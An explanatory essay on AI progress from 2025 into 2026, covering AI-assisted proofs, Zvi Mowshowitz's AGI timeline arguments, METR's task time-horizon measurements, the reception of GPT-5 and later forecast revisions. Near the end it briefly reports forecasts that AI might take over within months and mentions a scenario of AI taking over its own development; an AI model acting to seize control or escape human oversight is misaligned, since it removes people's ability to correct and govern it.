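These results answer Buzzard's open question. He and six co-authors now describe AI as "remarkably good at proving theorems" in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). The results are less decisive about what AI can do alone, because Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and guided Claude for months, though he said that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. OpenAI's large release of mathematics papers in October is better evidence on that point, because most of its results came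 from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Even so, Litt said in August that the models' best work covered only "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do.

The 2026 proofs provide less evidence about the claim that most excited Mowshowitz in 2025. OpenAI's team wanted methods for work that software can't check, but the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs were accepted quickly because software could check them. OpenAI's October release included many proofs in ordinary language, but it is too early to say how reliable they are. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, fewer than half of the 722 papers came with Lean code, and the authors have retracted three of the others because of a sign error.

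Later success also can't show how general OpenAI's 2025 method was. The Riemann proof came from another company's model, after sixteen more months of research. Burnham's objection still holds too, because it was about what the six olympiad problems could show in July 2025, and five of them were too easy to distinguish the new systems from the old.

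## What did Mowshowitz conclude about the pace of AI?

Mowshowitz concluded that AI was still improving very fast in 2025 and that AGI could plausibly arrive within several years, though almost certainly not by the end of 2026. He relied on the olympiad results and measurements of the length of tasks AI could complete. In August and September he defended this view against people who took the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 as a sign that progress had stalled.

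### The argument from task length

When Wei announced OpenAI's gold, he ranked mathematics tests by how long a top human needs for each problem. He estimated about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K, a set of school word problems; 1 minute for MATH, a harder benchmark; 10 minutes for AIME; and 100 minutes for the IMO. LLMs had advanced from each level to the next. Based on the contests' time limits, which the OpenAI team gave to Scientific American, the last step is slightly less than tenfold. AIME allows about three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each, and the IMO allows 90 minutes per problem.

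Litt had warned that research takes months or years. In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Mowshowitz agreed, but asked why progress should stop at 100-minute problems. He expected each tenfold increase in problem length to become easier as problems got longer. He wrote that an AI that can handle 100-minute problems may be far from handling 1,000-minute ones, but one that could handle million-minute problems, about eight years of full-time work, could probably handle billion-minute ones without fundamental changes.

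METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already developed a way to measure AI ability by task length. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do many of its tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon therefore measures task difficulty rather than the model's working time, which is usually much shorter than a person's.

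METR first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, but GPT-5 could not do every task shorter than that. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Each of Wei's steps is a tenfold rise, or 3.3 doublings, which takes about 23 months at that rate. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, put the doubling time for 2025 at around 135 days in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), which shortens each step to 15 months. A research project a thousand times as long as an olympiad problem, or about nine months of full-time work, is ten doublings further on,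 which would take almost six years at the slower rate and 3.7 years at the faster one.

These calculations assume a constant doubling time, whereas Mowshowitz expected the later doublings to come more easily. The data available in 2025 did not yet show that. METR had found that steady exponential growth fitted its results much better than a curve that keeps accelerating. The forum user tdko pointed out in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. The accelerating forecast in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about AI taking over its own development, put that figure at four hours by the end of the year. But Mowshowitz was mainly talking about much longer tasks, on which nobody had data. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR, saw a good argument that growth would eventually accelerate, because an AGI should have no limit on task length, but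 warned that one influential model's date for automated coding moves between 2028 and 2050 depending on the strength of that acceleration.

David White, a mathematician whom Mowshowitz quoted, thought the timing of the olympiad result fit the trend on METR's graph. If so, the medals were evidence that the trend was continuing, but only weak evidence that it was speeding up.

METR cautions that the graph's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When it applied the method to other areas, it found fairly similar horizons in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for operating a computer by sight. The human times are for somebody new to a project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced employee would often be faster. The margin of error has usually been about a factor of two in each direction.

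The graph's most important limitation for Mowshowitz's argument is that METR chooses self-contained tasks that software can score, unlike the olympiad's written proofs. METR found that AI performed substantially worse when METR judged the results as a whole instead of scoring them automatically, so the graph may overstate how quickly AI was becoming useful for work that is harder to check.

### The "reverse DeepSeek moment"

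OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025. Mowshowitz agreed with the critics that the company had botched the launch and overhyped the model. But in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* (2025) he argued that people were now underrating GPT-5, after overrating a Chinese model in January. That month DeepSeek had released r1, a reasoning model, and many observers decided that China had caught up. Mowshowitz considered r1 a good model but well behind the best American ones. He thought similar accidents of presentation had made r1 look better than it was and GPT-5 look worse.

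| | DeepSeek r1, January | GPT-5, August |
|---|---|---|
| Price | A "six million dollar" figure gave a false idea of its cost | People assumed OpenAI had spent far more on it than it had |
| First impressions | A clean app that displayed the model's reasoning went viral | Usage limits, missing features and complaints about the loss of an older model, GPT-4o, went viral |
| Timing | It came out at an ideal point between other releases | It followed an Anthropic release, and earlier OpenAI models had already delivered much of the gain |
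| Popular story | China had momentum | OpenAI had lost momentum |

Many users also judged GPT-5 by its fast version, although the slower GPT-5-Thinking was the better guide to what OpenAI could do. The router, which picks the version that answers each question, was faulty and made this worse.

According to Mowshowitz, the biggest problem was GPT-5's name, which led people to expect another jump as enormous as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI had made only one notable release between those two models, but it released GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Users therefore compared GPT-5 with a model a few months old and saw a modest improvement.

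METR's measurements support him on the longer comparison. The older estimates in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the original GPT-4's horizon at about five minutes in March 2023. GPT-5's was about 25 times as long, so the horizon had doubled roughly every six months. METR's *June-August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) said that recent progress might have been faster than the long-term trend.

The step from o3 to GPT-5 is harder to interpret. On the figures available that August, the horizon grew by 47% in just under four months, a doubling time of about 200 days. That matched the historical rate but was slower than the 135 days Greenblatt gave for the year. METR later revised its tasks, and the new figures imply a doubling time of about 140 days for the same step. The two models' margins of error overlap under either set of tasks, so "on trend" is a fair description of GPT-5, but the comparison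 can't establish whether it followed the historical trend or the faster one for 2025.

Some of Mowshowitz's other evidence is weaker because he accepts investors' judgment only when it agrees with his own. He treated the stock market's panic over r1 as a mistake, but its calm over GPT-5 as a sign that investors understood the situation.

He also responded to a Financial Times article about whether AI was "hitting a wall". It quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that chatbots were "not going to get much better". Mowshowitz took this to be about casual conversation, where chatbots often already answer simple questions well enough, and noted that Altman had also said the underlying models were still improving rapidly. The article also suggested that AI companies were turning into ordinary product businesses. Mowshowitz saw no conflict between selling products and trying to build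 AGI, and asked why profitable AI should make AGI less likely.

### Krishnan and Marcus

Mowshowitz worried that officials would base policy on the reaction to GPT-5. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had written that the notion of imminent AGI was a harmful distraction and "now effectively proven wrong". In the September post, Mowshowitz replied that this was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year, because GPT-5 gave some idea of what OpenAI had in development. He thought Krishnan's claim was plainly wrong over the several years that matter for policy. Prinz, a commenter he quoted, added that OpenAI had a better system than GPT-5, the unreleased model that won the olympiad gold.

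Gary Marcus had made a longer case in The New York Times, under a headline about the "fever dream" of imminent superintelligence breaking. He wrote that GPT-5 had failed simple mathematics questions and couldn't count reliably, and he took the model as evidence that scaling, or making models bigger, had "lost steam". Mowshowitz objected that the failures came from questions people had designed to trick the model, and that GPT-5 handled ordinary counting well. Litt, who had been cautious about the olympiad results, also thought this part of the essay was likely to mislead readers.

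On scaling, Mowshowitz replied that OpenAI had built GPT-5 for efficiency, so its modest gains couldn't show that bigger models would disappoint. Marcus insisted that GPT-5 was surely larger than GPT-4. Each was partly right. Greenblatt counted GPT-5 among several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, but doubted that OpenAI had given it a substantially better pretrained model (the model before reinforcement learning). He took that as some evidence that OpenAI expected little from more pretraining. Mowshowitz conceded that increasing size alone had become a less attractive investment, but said this was not new and that the labs had found other ways to improve their models.

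Mowshowitz and Marcus were closer on dates than their rhetoric suggested. When the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford asked about AGI in 4 to 15 years, Marcus said that 8 to 15 years (2033 to 2040) "might" be something they could agree on and that four was "awfully unlikely". Mowshowitz called this highly reasonable, but also astonishingly soon for something so important. He complained that Marcus's essay had given no such dates, so few readers would have guessed that Marcus thought AGI might be a decade away.

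### The 2031 guess

Mowshowitz considered AGI in 2026 effectively impossible. He would have bet heavily against 2027 as well, but did not rule it out. He thought people could defend a median forecast as early as 2028 or as late as 2040, or later if they believed that current approaches could not reach AGI. If forced to name a year, he would pick 2031. He held that estimate loosely and said he hadn't worked hard on it, because the exact year would change few decisions. He thought it would be a large mistake to say either that AGI almost certainly won't come within five years or that it almost certainly will within 15.

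Mowshowitz's timeline was much longer than Anthropic's. At the end of August, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark still thought that "powerful AI", the company's term for systems that would transform science and the economy, would be buildable by the end of 2026, with many copies running in 2027. Mowshowitz said he would be very surprised by that, though he didn't think anyone could rule it out. This is hard to reconcile with calling AGI in 2026 impossible, unless a company being able to build powerful AI in late 2026 doesn't count as AGI arriving that year. He drew roughly that distinction elsewhere in the post.

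Mowshowitz discounted Anthropic's dates because an earlier prediction by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had missed. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September, Mowshowitz put the share at about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that companies put into use. He thought Amodei had mainly misjudged how quickly people adopt new tools. Mowshowitz had said at the time that he would bet against the prediction, and now criticised himself for not being more sceptical.

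### Greenblatt and Ruthenis

Greenblatt looked at the same year and lengthened his timelines for AI that could fully automate AI research and development. At the start of 2025, he put the chance of this at 25% by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2033. On 20 August he lowered these to about 15% and 45%.

Mowshowitz accepted that progress had been somewhat faster than usual. But he had thought it quite plausible that AI companies would greatly expand reinforcement learning and make a much bigger leap, perhaps to an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. He also suspected that o3 had produced a one-off jump and that progress had since slowed towards its usual pace.

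Greenblatt expected the horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years, reaching two working weeks around the start of 2028. For full automation by 2029, he thought AI would probably need to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. That would require the horizon to double every 96 days, and he gave it about a 25% chance.

This is compatible with most of what Mowshowitz wrote. He was answering people who thought progress had stopped, and a result on trend is good evidence against them. Greenblatt had taken seriously the possibility that progress would run far ahead of the trend, and the same result is evidence against that too. Mowshowitz quoted Greenblatt approvingly on why the exact date of AGI matters less than the chance of something drastic within three years, but Mowshowitz did not say how much the summer's evidence should have lowered that chance.

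Thane Ruthenis, a writer on LessWrong, disagreed more fundamentally, accepting that AI was progressing rapidly but denying that this progress led to AGI. METR's graph can't settle that question, because if AGI needs an ability that short, well-defined tasks never test, the horizon could keep doubling for years without AI getting any closer to AGI. Mowshowitz left room for this view when he allowed for medians beyond 2040.

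### Measurements and forecasts since then

For a few months METR's figures stayed close to the trend. It measured OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes in November 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then reached 4 hours 49 minutes, although the margin of error ran from under two hours to more than 20 hours.

In January 2026 METR published its revised task set, which had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer instead of 14. Its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but for models released since 2024 it fell to 89 days. At that rate, AI would get through one of Wei's tenfold steps in under ten months. These estimates depend partly on which tasks METR chose, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest.

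Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. If horizons had grown from GPT-5's revised figure at the rate Greenblatt expected, they would have reached about seven and a half hours by then. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

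Greenblatt changed his mind again in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), raising his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 to just under 30%, higher than his estimate before GPT-5. Recent models had repeatedly beaten his expectations. He thought AI already had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

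This is the best support so far for Mowshowitz's guess that longer tasks would become easier. Greenblatt explained that an AI can write its own tests, run them and keep fixing what fails, so a mistake rarely ruins the project. Once it recovers from errors reliably enough, the length of the task matters less and less. But this explanation applies only when the work is easy to check. Greenblatt found that AI still made poor choices on tasks that require judgement, and was improving more slowly at them.

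The *AI 2027* team also moved its forecasts earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire software engineering staff had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026) predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and companies could no longer expand it so quickly.

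In November 2026, after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, according to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even a doubling would go beyond what Mowshowitz defended in 2025, when he needed only to show that progress had not slowed.

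The report led many people to revise their forecasts, which Mowshowitz (2026) collected in *Quickly, There's No Time* on 18 November. Paul Christiano, the more cautious party to the olympiad bet, now thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030.

Others have changed their forecasts less. On 27 November, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) introduced a conversation between Kokotajlo, who expected superintelligence in 2027, and the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median for full automation was 2040. Erdil's date is still within the range of medians that Mowshowitz had called defensible for AGI, but Kokotajlo's is earlier than that range.
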